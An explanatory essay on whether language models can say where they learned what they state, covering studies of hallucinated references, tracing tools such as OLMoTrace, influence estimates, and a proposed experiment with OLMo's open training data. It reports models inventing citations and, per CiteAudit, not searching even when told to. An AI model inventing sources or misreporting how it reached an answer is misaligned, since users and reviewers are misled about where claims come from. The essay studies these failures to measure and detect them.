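Users who want to know where a claim comes from often ask for a reference. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, checked 69,557 references from ten models against three databases. The share that failed a strict match ranged from 11.4 per cent for GPT-5-mini to 56.8 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5. With a looser match, 9.3 to 23.8 per cent failed, so many of the strict failures were probably garbled versions of real works. *GhostCite* (2026) found invalid references in 14 to 95 per cent of cases across 13 models.

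A model may name a real paper as its source even if it learned the information elsewhere. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) found that GPT-4.1 gave more accurate bibliographic details for papers with more citations, and almost perfect details for those with more than about 1,000 citations. A much-cited paper appears in many other papers' reference lists, so a model could learn its title and authors without learning anything from the paper itself.

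Models have some information that could help them recognise references they have invented. Agrawal (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, asked models, including GPT-4, further questions about references. The models often named inconsistent authors for invented works but the correct authors for real ones. Naser found that 88.9 per cent of the references a model gave in at least two of three runs were real, compared with 28.6 per cent of those it gave only once. In both cases, a researcher could detect invented references by comparing several replies, but this doesn't show that a model would notice it was inventing a reference while writing it.

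Tests of newer models are related to this question but don't answer it. *HalluHard* (2026) counted how many wrong references from the first turn of a conversation the model repeated later. GPT-5 repeated 16 of 299, and GPT-5-thinking repeated 21 of 223. The models may have recognised some of the other references as wrong, or had no reason to mention them again.

GPT-5.2 detected many forged references but also flagged nearly half of the genuine ones, according to The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences*. The test measured how well it checked references in general, not whether it could recognise its own. *CiteAudit* (2026), the study behind the article, found that models didn't reliably search even when told to, so it is hard to know whether such verdicts came from a search or from memory.

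Invented references could also enter the training data of later models. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, cites an estimate by Zhao and colleagues that papers from 2025 alone contain 146,932 such references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) warns that authors and automated tools copy entries from earlier reference lists. A model that repeats one of these references may be accurately recalling its training data, even though the cited work doesn't exist.

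### Tracing an answer from outside

Researchers who have the training data can look for an answer's source without asking the model. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) introduced a tool that finds the longest stretches of a model's output that appear word for word in its training data, then retrieves the documents containing them and ranks those documents by relevance. A sorted index lets the tool find a phrase among trillions of tokens, much as a reader finds a word in a dictionary.

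Exact matching can miss a source that the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with changed variable names. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens but fell far behind another method on snippets longer than 15 tokens, because each changed name interrupts the match.

A match also doesn't prove that the model learned the text from that document, since the same words may appear in many others. Even when there is no match, the model may have trained on something similar. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) describes removing passages from a model's training data and retraining the model. The new model could still complete some of them word for word, presumably because similar passages remained in the data.

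Influence estimates measure how much a training document affected an answer. Researchers calculate roughly how the answer's log-probability would change if the document had counted slightly more in training:

influence ≈ ∇log p(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇log p(document).

Each ∇ is the direction in which a small change to the weights would most increase that text's probability. If the two directions are similar, training on the document also tends to make the answer more probable. H describes how steeply the training loss rises as the weights move from their current values, and its inverse gives less importance to changes that would make the model worse on the rest of its training data.

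Khalifa and colleagues cite 2023 work by Grosse and colleagues that scaled this method up to large models. To measure a document's effect directly, researchers would have to retrain the model without it, which takes far too much computation to do for every document. A document can also influence an answer without stating the fact. For example, a page about the Panama Canal could make a correct answer about the Suez Canal more likely by teaching the model how such sentences are usually worded.

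Neither method involves a judgment by the model. OLMoTrace would find the same matches if a person had written the answer. An influence estimate uses the model's weights, but the researchers do the calculation, and the model needn't be able to report the result. Both methods could help researchers establish the true sources and score a model's reports against them.

Other methods infer whether a model was trained on something. *As If We've Met Before* (2025) found that models are less uncertain about text they were trained on. Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Have You Ever Seen Them?*, question a model about a person or other entity and infer from its answers whether its training data contained related information. At best, these methods show that something is familiar to the model, not where in its training it appeared.

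### A test with open training data

No published study seems to have directly tested whether current models, without special training, can say where in their training they learned a fact. The data needed for such a test are available for OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes as the only open models whose developers have released the data from all three stages of training (pre-training, mid-training and post-training).

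A researcher could search OLMo's training data for facts that appear in only one document, checking for rewordings as well as exact matches. For each fact that OLMo can state correctly, she could ask it to choose between the true source and an about equally plausible document from its training data. For a fact about a canal, the two might be articles from different engineering journals. She could give the same choices to a copy of OLMo saved before it trained on the true source, to measure how often plausibility alone leads to the right answer.

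This might leave few usable facts, because a model is less likely to learn something that appears only once in its training data. She could instead invent 1,000 facts and train two copies of the model on them. For the first copy, she would put a random half of the facts in encyclopaedia articles and the rest in forum posts, and for the second she would swap them. If the copies judged only by plausibility, they should give much the same reports. If their reports differed according to where the facts appeared in each copy's training data, the reports would have to depend on that training.

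Suppose the first copy attributes 80 per cent of its 500 encyclopaedia facts to the encyclopaedia, but also 72 per cent of its 500 forum facts. Its d' is about 0.26, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.09 to 0.43, and its c is about −0.71. It can tell the sources apart slightly better than chance, but it has a strong bias towards naming the encyclopaedia, whichever source a fact came from.

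The researcher should also include invented facts that neither copy has seen, and allow "neither" as an answer, to find out whether the models claim sources for things they never learned. She should check whether a model says "I learned this from Wikipedia" only because that sentence is common in its training data. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) traced models' statements about themselves by counting similar statements in their training data and tracking the behaviour across 66 checkpoints saved during pre-training. The same method could work here.

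A model might remember something about a document without being able to name it, as a person may forget a book's title but remember what else was in the chapter. A researcher could test this by giving models a fact and asking which of two others appeared in the same document. She could first test models that have had no practice at such questions, then train them on questions about a separate set of facts and test them again. If they succeeded only after this practice, their original training had left them with information about the source that they could use but didn't when simply asked.
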